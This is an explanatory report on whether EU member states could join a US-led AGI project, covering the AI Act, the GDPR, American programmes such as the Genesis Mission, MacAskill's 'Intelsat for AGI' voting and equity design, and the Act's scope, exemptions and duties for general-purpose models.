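# Could EU Member States Join a US-Led AGI Project? The AI Act, Data Protection Law and American Pressure

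## European digital law and the idea of an American AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Several American companies aim to build it. Since 2024, several writers and one body that advises the US Congress have predicted or urged that the US government take charge of the effort, perhaps with allied countries as members. Many of those allies are among the 27 member states of the European Union (EU), which has a law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, and a strict law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The US government has campaigned against EU digital rules. A member state that wanted to join would therefore have to deal with American opposition to laws it cannot set aside, as well as with the laws themselves.

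The term "US-led AGI project" covers any project to build AGI that the US government directs, or controls by majority vote, whether or not allied governments are members.

### How an EU regulation binds a member state

The AI Act and the GDPR are both regulations, the most direct form of EU legislation. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a regulation binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state. Directly applicable means that no national parliament has to pass anything first. The same text is law in Warsaw and in Lisbon, and a citizen or a company can rely on it before a national court. (A directive, the other main type, sets a goal and leaves each state to write its own law.)

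As a rule, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a regulation. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend and adopt it together. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population. A regulation therefore binds even the states that voted against it. Austria voted against the GDPR in 2016 but has had to apply it since May 2018.

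National authorities and courts do most of the day-to-day enforcement, but in some fields the Commission enforces the rules itself. Its AI Office, for example, supervises general-purpose models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on what a regulation means.

A member state could not reliably promise Washington that EU rules would not apply to a joint project. Since *Costa v ENEL* in 1964, the Court of Justice has held that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. In 1973 it ruled against Italy, which had failed to carry out part of a dairy scheme that it had opposed in the Council. The Court held that a state may not apply a regulation selectively because it disagreed with parts of it. If a government persists, the Commission can take it to court, and the fines can be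 large. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for ignoring an earlier judgment on asylum. Even if the Commission chose not to act, a private party could bring the matter before a national court.

A government can use the discretion that EU law leaves it, mainly on national security. The EU treaties reserve this area to the member states, and the AI Act exempts certain military, defence and security uses. A government can also press for an amendment, which needs a Commission proposal, the votes of other governments and the Parliament's approval.

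### The AI Act and the GDPR in outline

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, aims to promote trustworthy AI. It sorts systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases. High-risk systems, which have sensitive uses such as hiring or scoring exams, must meet the strictest product rules, while most other systems face light duties or none. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system or model and bring it to the EU market, and on deployers, including public bodies, who use AI systems in their work. Providers based outside Europe are also covered once their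 product is on the EU market. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and authorities in each member state supervise most of the rest.

The GDPR protects people's personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. It binds all organisations, public or private, that decide why and how to process such data, and all contractors that process it for them. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Organisations need a legal ground to process personal data and a further justification to send it outside the EU. Independent data protection authorities in each member state enforce the regulation, coordinate through the European Data Protection Board, and can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

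Neither the AI Act nor EU data protection law mentions AGI. But a model able to do nearly all human work would almost certainly count as a general-purpose model if its builders offered it in Europe, and its training data would almost certainly contain facts about living Europeans.

### Why anyone expects Washington to build AGI

American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest models, so the US government is the natural candidate to take over frontier AI development. The argument that it should do so starts from the advantage AGI might give its owner. A system that can do nearly all human work can also do AI research, so its owner might improve it faster than rivals could copy it, and turn a lead of months into a lasting one in weapons, cyber operations and industry.

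*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a higher bar than AGI, artificial superintelligence, which would exceed human ability. It claims that private laboratories believe they are about to develop it, that it could give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage, and that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If all three claims are right, leaving the work to private firms looks reckless. But the first two are forecasts, and the companies that make them have an interest in others believing them.

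In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that the US government will take control, after which the leading laboratories will merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a coalition of democracies will form. Europe would become involved through that coalition.

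Others want a different kind of large national effort, or doubt that one will happen. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepts that American leadership in AGI is vital but calls the Manhattan model too narrow, and prefers the Apollo programme, which involved much more of American society. *Soft nationalization* concludes that a single government-run project is legally, politically and practically unlikely. The frontier AI industry has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, which makes it unlike nuclear research in the 1940s. Washington would instead gain control over the laboratories gradually, through whichever policies suit it. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, still support outright public ownership, for reasons that have little to do with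 China. They hope it would align the models to democratic values instead of corporate profit.

### What the US government runs in late 2026

The largest federal AI programme with foreign participation is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. Its founding text, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), sets up a platform that joins the supercomputers of the national laboratories, secure cloud computing and federal scientific datasets. Researchers are to use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it contains no plan to build a general system or to take over the companies that are trying to build one, so Genesis does not appear to be the AGI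 project that the forecasts describe.

A year on, Genesis has grown quickly along those lines. *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating federal agencies and a first supercomputer in operation. The projects include work on reactor licensing and electricity grid simulation, and the goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. Because Genesis already brings together federal computing, government data and the leading companies, a later administration could build something more like an AGI project on it, though that would require a new decision.

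The term "Super Intelligence" in US federal documents does not indicate how capable a system is. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. The order gives the new term the old statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the Department of Energy now announces Genesis grants that "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and that half of the listed projects from its Office of Science still have "AI" in their names.

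Other programmes buy, inspect or sell the companies' products. A national security memorandum of June 2026 directs the armed forces and intelligence services to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, and to drive the construction of high-security computing facilities for future models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Department of War had already reached agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. Under an executive order of the same month, the government asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The American AI Exports Program, which dates from July 2025, promotes the sale of American AI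 abroad, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*.

This looks more like what *Soft nationalization* predicted than like Aschenbrenner's merged laboratories. The government is a large customer with growing access and some leverage, but the companies still decide what to build. If the government gains control through contracts and access rules, there may never be a founding treaty for European states to sign. They would take part in the "project" mainly by buying from American firms, leasing sites to them and supplying them.

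Of these programmes, Genesis comes closest to having allied governments as members. In June 2026 Japan became its first international partner. According to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, if its legislature approves the money. Eleven joint teams will link twelve American national laboratories with twelve Japanese research institutions and share computers, including Japan's Fugaku. This is a research partnership, and the announcement describes no Japanese vote on how the Mission runs.

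Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, said in June that he expected to announce more partners later in 2026. According to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026), he wants strong allies that share American values on scientific integrity and democracy. As of early December, Japan still appears to be the only partner. A Japanese official said at the June event that the two sides were still discussing how to handle and share important data, which would be harder for an EU state because of the GDPR. There is interest in Europe. In April, Gil told a US-Italian meeting in Washington that "a limited number of trusted partners" could take part, and Decode39's *Italy among the key players in the Genesis mission?* interpreted the remark as a concrete opening for Italy, although Gil had not named the country.

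### Five ways a European state could take part

"Joining" can mean very different things, and the law that applies changes with the role.

A governing member has a vote on how the project runs, which no existing AI programme offers. The nearest precedent is Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, in which the American member began with a majority of the votes and several of today's EU states held smaller shares. One published proposal would copy Intelsat's design for an AGI project. A governing member would sign an international agreement, so its first legal constraint would be the EU treaties, which limit what member states may agree with parties outside the EU in fields where the Union has already legislated.

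A host provides land, power and buildings for data centres. Finland has hosted a Google data centre at Hamina since 2011. Most duties under the AI Act depend on someone offering or using AI in the EU, so a data centre that trains a model for use elsewhere raises relatively few questions under that law. The GDPR can still apply to personal data processed there, and ordinary planning and energy rules also apply.

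Suppliers contribute equipment, talent or data. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that producers of the most advanced chips depend on, which gives the Netherlands more weight as a supplier than its size would suggest. Machines need export licences for some destinations, and datasets about people fall under the GDPR. Researchers would also be subject to American rules. The Genesis order already calls for vetting outside collaborators and making them comply with US classification and export-control requirements.

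A customer buys or licenses the finished system. Estonia has done this on a small scale with today's technology. Its arrangement with OpenAI gives secondary-school pupils a version of ChatGPT. The American AI Exports Program was set up to promote larger deals. The AI Act applies most fully to customers' deals, because the American builder becomes a provider on the EU market and the ministry or hospital that uses the system becomes a deployer. The GDPR also applies wherever the system handles personal data.

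A member state can be a signatory to a political declaration, as Italy was in April 2026 when it and the United States committed to closer work on AI, high-performance computing and other sciences. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the 15th U.S.-Italy Joint Commission Meeting* also records Italian funding for joint research projects in 2027 and 2028. Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, offers the role of signatory to a wider group of countries. EU law has little bearing on a declaration that creates no legal obligations, at least until someone tries to carry it out.

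One state could hold several of these five roles at once, and a refusal in one would not settle the others. The question is which roles are barred to an EU member state, which are burdensome, and which are open. A role is barred if EU law forbids it and the state cannot lift the ban alone. It is burdensome if the state may take it but must accept heavy compliance work, delay or a dispute with its EU partners. It is open if EU law adds nothing significant.

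## What a US-led AGI project would ask of a European member

No existing AI programme gives allied governments a vote, so the terms of governing membership have to come from proposals. The most concrete is "Intelsat for AGI", by the philosopher Will MacAskill, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He lists clauses with his reasons for each, then gives a draft treaty in plain English.

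He calls the plan work in progress, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and does not intend to continue this line of research. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant about any international project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems safe. The plan is still worth examining because its clauses are specific enough to compare with EU law. His definition of AGI also requires the system to do the work more cheaply than human experts.

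### The clauses of "Intelsat for AGI"

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would join them because advanced chips depend on their industries. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later. The other 25 EU member states, including France, could only buy in as non-founding members, like China, very large companies and the EU itself.

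Members would own the project in proportion to what they paid. The US would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15 percent. Another 23 percent would go on sale in stages to non-founding members, and the last 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing". MacAskill expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much and the eight founders split their 15 percent evenly, Germany and the Netherlands would each owe around $20 billion, roughly forty times what Japan plans to put into the Genesis Mission.

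In return for a share of the profits and a say in decisions, members would restrict frontier training outside the project. Forethought's draft treaty would let a member allow a training run above 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP) only if the project approved it and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. That threshold is a hundred times the one at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The project could change it later, apparently by an ordinary vote.

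Private companies would build the models, and the project would own them. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, and wants the members to fund training runs three or even ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

Half of the computing capacity would be in the US and half in the other founding countries. If those eight countries split their half evenly, Germany and the Netherlands would together host an eighth of the total. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, so that the US could not simply take them over once AGI existed. MacAskill concedes in the newsletter edition that the US might refuse this. As a fallback, he proposes that each founding country own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. A European government could then withdraw its own share of the computing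 but could not stop the rest.

The founders would also split control of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Each founder would hold an encrypted part, and decryption would take the consent of six of the nine. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing or something similar. This method hides a key as one point on a degree-five polynomial curve and gives each founder a different point on it. Any six of these points are enough to work out the curve and the key, but five reveal nothing about the key. The protection probably weakens once a model is in use, because the data centre's operator then works with decrypted weights, unless special hardware hides them.

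An EU state could also stay out. If it agreed not to train frontier models, it would be in good standing. It could then buy restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products with members, who would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also receive a free share of the 10 percent of the project's equity that is divided among countries, half equally and half by population. Spain would receive about 0.06 percent of the project. A country that refused to give up training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

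### Who would win the votes

Votes are proportional to equity, so the US, with 52 percent, wins every ordinary decision even if all the other members oppose it. This is deliberate, because the core idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries influence over a small number of major decisions and let the US run the project day to day. The budget and the size of training runs are not among those major decisions, so the US could probably settle both alone.

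Major decisions include which goals and limits developers train into the AI, whether to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. The draft treaty adds choosing the contractor, amending the treaty and ruling on who is in good standing. In the main text, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

A major decision needs the support of two thirds of the nine founders, which is six, so four refusals block it. Germany and the Netherlands would need two more founders on their side to do that. Japan and South Korea are the obvious candidates, because the four chip-supplying states could together block a decision even if all of the Five Eyes supported it.

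The two-thirds test on votes is less stable, because companies can buy equity but get no votes with it. Every share a company buys shrinks the pool of votes and raises the American percentage of the remaining votes.

| Who holds the 23 points on sale | Points that carry votes | US share of votes | Further points the US needs for two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries hold all 23 | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
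| Countries and companies hold half each | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Companies hold all 23 | 77 | 67.5% | None |

If countries bought all 23 points, the US and the eight other founders would together have 67 percent, just over the threshold. A single dissenting founder could then force the US to seek support from smaller shareholders. If companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points, the US would meet the threshold alone. It would probably also do so on the project's first day, before any of the points had been bought. These figures assume that the 10 points for countries in good standing carry votes, which the plan leaves unclear. If they do not, the US share is higher in every row of the table and reaches 77.6 percent in the last.

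So the headcount of founders is a European government's main protection, and the draft treaty leaves it out. The draft requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision, and it also omits the kill switches and the split weights. If companies held at least 22 of the 23 points on sale, the draft would let the US decide alone when to deploy a model and amend the treaty alone. This is probably an oversight in an unfinished document, since MacAskill says elsewhere that he wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions. But a European negotiator who started from the draft would have to get all three protections added.

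Buying more equity would not give EU states enough votes to block decisions. If the other 25 EU states bought all 23 points, and Germany and the Netherlands each held an average founder's share, the 27 together would have 26.75 percent of the votes, but blocking takes more than a third. It is also unclear whether the EU could vote if it joined in its own name, because the main text gives votes only to countries, while the draft treaty withholds them only from companies and individuals.

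### How the original Intelsat changed

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that MacAskill took as his model, began with even stronger American control. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company, to build a worldwide satellite system with other nations. Two years later the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that made COMSAT the system's manager. The agreements allocated votes based on estimates of international telephone traffic, which gave the US 60.1 percent. They also guaranteed the US at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined.

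The US needed a further 12.5 percent of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On some matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

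The European governments had negotiated as a bloc to increase their bargaining power, and the voting rule gave them weight as a bloc. MacAskill instead counts founders individually, with two of the nine from the EU, a difference that a European government used to acting through the Union would probably notice.

The allies accepted American control in the 1960s partly because it was temporary. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, the year the network achieved global coverage, and the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) came into force in 1973. The agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent, ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition that ran to 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional networks. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. In May 2025, ITSO, the treaty body that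 remains, was still working out its relationship with the company because Intelsat was about to merge with SES, a Luxembourg satellite operator (ITSO, *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5*, 2025).

The AGI plan has the same two stages. Members would agree permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The promise of new talks looks weaker this time. In 1964 all parties expected the American lead to shrink, which would improve Europe's position when the talks reopened. With AGI the lead might grow, and Forethought concedes in its history that the US may then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. The talks could also come after AGI exists, when Washington might no longer need Dutch machines or German money.

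Europe has more to bargain with at the outset than it had in 1964, because the US cannot currently make the most advanced chips without ASML, whereas it could have built the satellites without any allied technology. A European government that wanted a fixed date for reducing the American vote would do best to demand it before the project starts.

### What other designs would give Europe

A purely national project would give European governments no vote. The commission that advised Congress in 2024 had this model in mind, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Europe would probably contribute anyway, by selling chip-making equipment, matching American export controls and losing researchers to the project. In return, it would get whatever access the US chose to sell and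 any military protection that an ally's lead might bring.

Britain joined the wartime Manhattan Project under written agreements of 1943 and 1944, which promised that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) uses the case to argue that American promises to other governments are fragile. US courts follow a later act of Congress even when it conflicts with a treaty the Senate has approved, so "Intelsat for AGI" has the same weakness. The kill switches and split weights are therefore more valuable to a European member than any voting rule, because they would still work if the US stopped honouring the treaty.

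Bostrom would rather rely on property rights. In his model, one or several companies develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. In one version, the US lets any one country hold up to, say, 20 percent, and reserves the shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. The US would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. If it broke the promise, foreign shareholders could sue, because the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes property. Bostrom thinks we are already close to this, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, although a few insiders control both companies.

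A European government would contribute little except money, and would receive dividends and some shareholder votes. It could still regulate AI products at home and shut out a company that broke local law, so membership would require no change to the AI Act or the GDPR. The weak point is access to the technology, because a shareholder has no right to buy the product and Bostrom accepts that Washington might restrict exports of the most capable systems. The US would also collect most of the tax on the profits, and it can use its existing review of foreign investment to cap foreign stakes or limit what foreign owners may know.

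A laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, is the design that would give European governments the most say. CERN's member states each have one vote and pay according to national income. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A CERN for AGI would need very large public contributions, and in return each member would get an equal vote and full access to the research. But it would not really be US-led, and Washington has little reason to accept one vote among many while American companies are ahead. Bostrom also doubts that a laboratory with staff from many countries could keep its work secret or move as fast as a company. To be secure, the laboratory would have to drop CERN's publication rule, which is much of CERN's appeal to its members.

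At the end of 2026, American policy is closest to a national race with foreign customers. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the US government promises to win the race for "Super Intelligence" and presents allies as buyers of American chips, models and standards. When Washington invites European governments to join something, it asks much less of them than MacAskill would. In October 2026, Germany, Italy, Poland, Greece, Bulgaria and Cyprus were among 16 countries that endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a US-led declaration on science. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), they pledged to widen researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing, and to invest in young scientists. The declaration does not set up a joint project. The Netherlands, which MacAskill would make a founder, is not among the 16.

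### The clauses that touch EU law

The trade clause may be the hardest for an EU state. Under MacAskill's plan, members cut off all AI-related trade with countries that are not in good standing. Suppose Germany joined and France, wanting to keep its own developers free, refused to limit frontier training. The project would then require Germany to embargo French AI, but the EU treaties guarantee free movement of goods and services between the two countries, so Germany could not honour both commitments. A developer in Munich could also avoid the training limit by moving to an EU state that had not joined. Both clauses would work much better if all 27 EU states accepted them together.

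Secrecy would be a new burden for members. An AGI project could not be as open as Intelsat, which gave its members free access to all technical information, although American arms-export rules made it hard for the consortium to get information from military satellite systems. In the discussion under the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, defenders of the idea suggested that members share only some of the information and that their governments provide state-level security for AI developers on their territory. Such secrecy could conflict with European regulators' legal powers to question developers.

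Data is the least developed part of the plan. The draft treaty lets members contribute services or products instead of money but does not mention datasets. A government with a tight budget and good health or tax records might well offer those records.

| Clause | What a European founder would have to do | EU law it touches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training ban | Prevent training runs above 10^27 FLOP on its territory unless the project approves them | The AI Act's common rules for general-purpose models; freedom to provide services across the EU |
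| Hosting | Provide sites and power for part of the non-American half of the computing, and give other founders access to the kill switches | Environmental and energy rules; limits on state aid if the government subsidises a site; the GDPR if the servers process personal data |
| Data supply | Possibly contribute datasets in place of money | The GDPR, including its limits on sending personal data to the US; copyright |
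| Market access | Admit the project's products, and stop AI-related trade with countries not in good standing | The AI Act's duties for providers and deployers; free movement of goods and services; the EU's exclusive power over external trade |
| Secrecy | Protect weights and research from theft, and limit who may see them | The AI Office's powers to request information and examine models; individuals' rights under the GDPR; the national security exemption |

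## When the AI Act would apply to such a project

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies when certain events happen in the EU, such as a sale, the first use of a system, or the use of a system's output, regardless of who owns the model or where its developers work. An American project could stay outside the Act for years and come within it on the day of its first sale in the EU. A government assessing its position has to look for such an event, check each exemption, and then work out the duties.

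The Act treats models and systems separately. Under *Recital 97*, a model is a component, and it becomes a system when developers add other parts such as a user interface. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.)

### Events that bring a project within the Act

Under the current version of Article 2, the Act covers a foreign provider that places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or puts a system into service there. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone in the EU uses their system's output. If American officials ran a system in Virginia and sent its diagnoses to a hospital in Lyon, the Act would apply to them even though no software had left the US. This rule on output refers only to systems, so it does not clearly trigger the duties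 on general-purpose models.

Those duties depend on market placement, which means first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind the courts, but they indicate how the Commission will enforce the law. According to the law firm Freshfields, their examples of market placement include running the model as a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure, and offering it through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. So a US-led project could keep its weights in Nevada and still place the model on the EU market.

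The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, so the US Department of Energy could be one. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that the guidelines also count as a provider anyone who commissions a model from a third party and places it on the market. In a consortium, the coordinator may be the provider, depending on the case. Under MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", private companies would build the models and the project would own them, so the project would probably be the provider. Germany, with less than 2 percent of the equity, would not become a provider just by being a member.

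Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market but a European firm still builds the model into a product it sells there, the European firm becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

### The military and national security exemption

Four exemptions could matter to an AGI project, and only two of them mention models.

| Provision | What it exempts | Wording |
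| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 2(3) | Exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | "AI systems" |
| Article 2(4) | Use by foreign authorities and international organisations in law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or its members | "AI systems" |
| Article 2(6) | Development and use for the sole purpose of scientific research and development | "AI systems or AI models" |
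| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before market placement or first use | "AI systems or AI models" |

Article 2(3) exempts a system "where and in so far as" someone markets it, puts it into service or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This covers private contractors as well as ministries. The Act also does not apply if a system stays outside the EU and Europeans use its output, such as a threat assessment, only for defence.

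The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrow for a technology as general as AGI. Under Recital 24, a provider that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act. An AGI project intended to recover its costs would probably have civilian purposes from the start. The recital does exempt a defence ministry's use of a civilian system for defence, but the provider's civilian sales remain covered by the Act.

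If a defence ministry uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the system comes within the Act. The ministry must then ensure that the system complies, unless it already does. For example, if the Dutch defence ministry used a classified American system to help the tax authority look for fraud, the Dutch state would be responsible for the system's compliance, even though the US government might refuse to share the technical documentation.

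Security services also have to distinguish national security, which the exemption covers, from public security, which it does not. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou's article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, stresses how difficult this is. A system that searches for terrorists may serve both purposes. It is also unclear whose national security counts. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that the treaty clause behind the exemption concerns only the member states, so an American security purpose might not qualify. A plainly military purpose looks safer, because recital 24 bases the military exemption partly on public international law, which also binds American forces.

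The exemption in Article 2(4) would hardly help a US agency building AGI, because it covers only cooperation between police forces and courts, and only if the foreign side adequately protects people's fundamental rights. The exemption would be unnecessary if the Act never applied to foreign authorities, so a US agency cannot assume that being a government body puts it outside the law. It is much less certain whether the Commission could collect a fine from a foreign state, since states enjoy immunity from many legal proceedings.

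### Does the military exemption cover models?

A court could take the difference in wording between "AI systems" and "AI systems or AI models" literally and conclude that Article 2(3) does not exempt general-purpose models. Anyone who placed a general-purpose model on the EU market would then have to meet the Act's obligations for such models, even if all their customers were armed forces.

There are good arguments against the literal reading. Article 2(3) begins by leaving the member states' powers over national security untouched "in any event", and that sentence is not limited to systems. Enforcing the model duties against a ministry's supplier could also defeat the exemption for systems, because the ministry cannot run the system without the model. And a government that gives a model to an ally may not be engaged in a commercial activity, in which case nobody has placed the model on the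 market. This last argument would not help a private contractor that sold the model to the ally.

A court would probably hold that the AI Act does not apply to supplying a model to a member state for purely military use. But the Act's wording leaves enough doubt that a company supplying several European armies would want written assurance from the Commission, though even that assurance would not bind the Court of Justice.

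### Research, development and internal use

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. This could cover years of work on an AGI project, although testing in real-world conditions is excluded and other EU law still applies. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that the exemption's exact extent is unclear. It might cover planning experiments, training a base model on a large body of data and improving it with further training, or only some of these activities.

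Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that are specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Genesis Mission's purpose is scientific, so a successor that built AGI might try to use this exemption. But recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and the Act doesn't define either term. Product-oriented research loses its exemption once the resulting system is put into service.

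Pistillo separates the two by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. For AI, this suggests judging research by its scale and purpose. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the fault would count as scientific research. Work to make a company's training process more efficient would be product-oriented.

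Neither test is reliable, as Pistillo recognises. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is large and clearly scientific, and the GDPR's description of scientific research has no size limit. Purpose is difficult to judge because a general discovery about learning may be used in a product a year later. Even so, a model meant to do almost any job would have trouble meeting a test that includes the words "specifically" and "sole". A system built only for fusion physics has a better claim to the exemption, and the word "or" in Article 2(6) might extend it to a general-purpose model inside that system.

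A developer might also keep a finished model for its own use. Under recital 97, the Act's duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". A natural reading is that the duties apply to a frontier model even if it is used only internally. The objection is that Article 2 covers models only once someone places them on the market, and a recital cannot extend that scope.

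Pistillo has a way around this objection:

1. To do useful work inside a company, a model usually needs tools, permissions and an interface, which make it part of a system.
2. A developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
3. Under recital 97, a developer that puts its own model into its own system, and that system into service, counts as having placed the model on the market.
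4. The model duties then apply, although no outsider has ever used the model.

He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems with narrower, weaker models but leave out the strongest ones. The Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of market placement. But he still considers the question open, and his second step requires use in the EU. The argument would not apply if a developer kept the model, the staff who use it and all its output in the US.

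### Why an AGI model would face the strictest duties

Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A standard estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

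Take a model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is twelve times the threshold, which the model would pass after about 1.7 trillion tokens, a twelfth of the way through training. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. If this model used a tenth of them, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, still above the threshold. Even with every parameter counted, the total is only about an eighth of the 10^27 above which members of MacAskill's project would need its approval for a training run. A European laboratory could therefore train such a model without the project's approval, but it would have to meet the Act's strictest duties for models if it sold the result in the EU.

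A provider can argue under Article 52 that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, though that claim would be implausible for AGI. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk because of its abilities, so training an AGI with less computing power would not exempt it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Providers can often know this before training ends, because they allocate the computing power in advance (Recital 112).

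### What the provider would have to do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some relief for open-source models. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request;
- tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

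The copyright policy must respect the reservations of authors and publishers who have excluded their works from data mining, and recital 106 extends this to training outside the EU. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative within the EU under Article 54.

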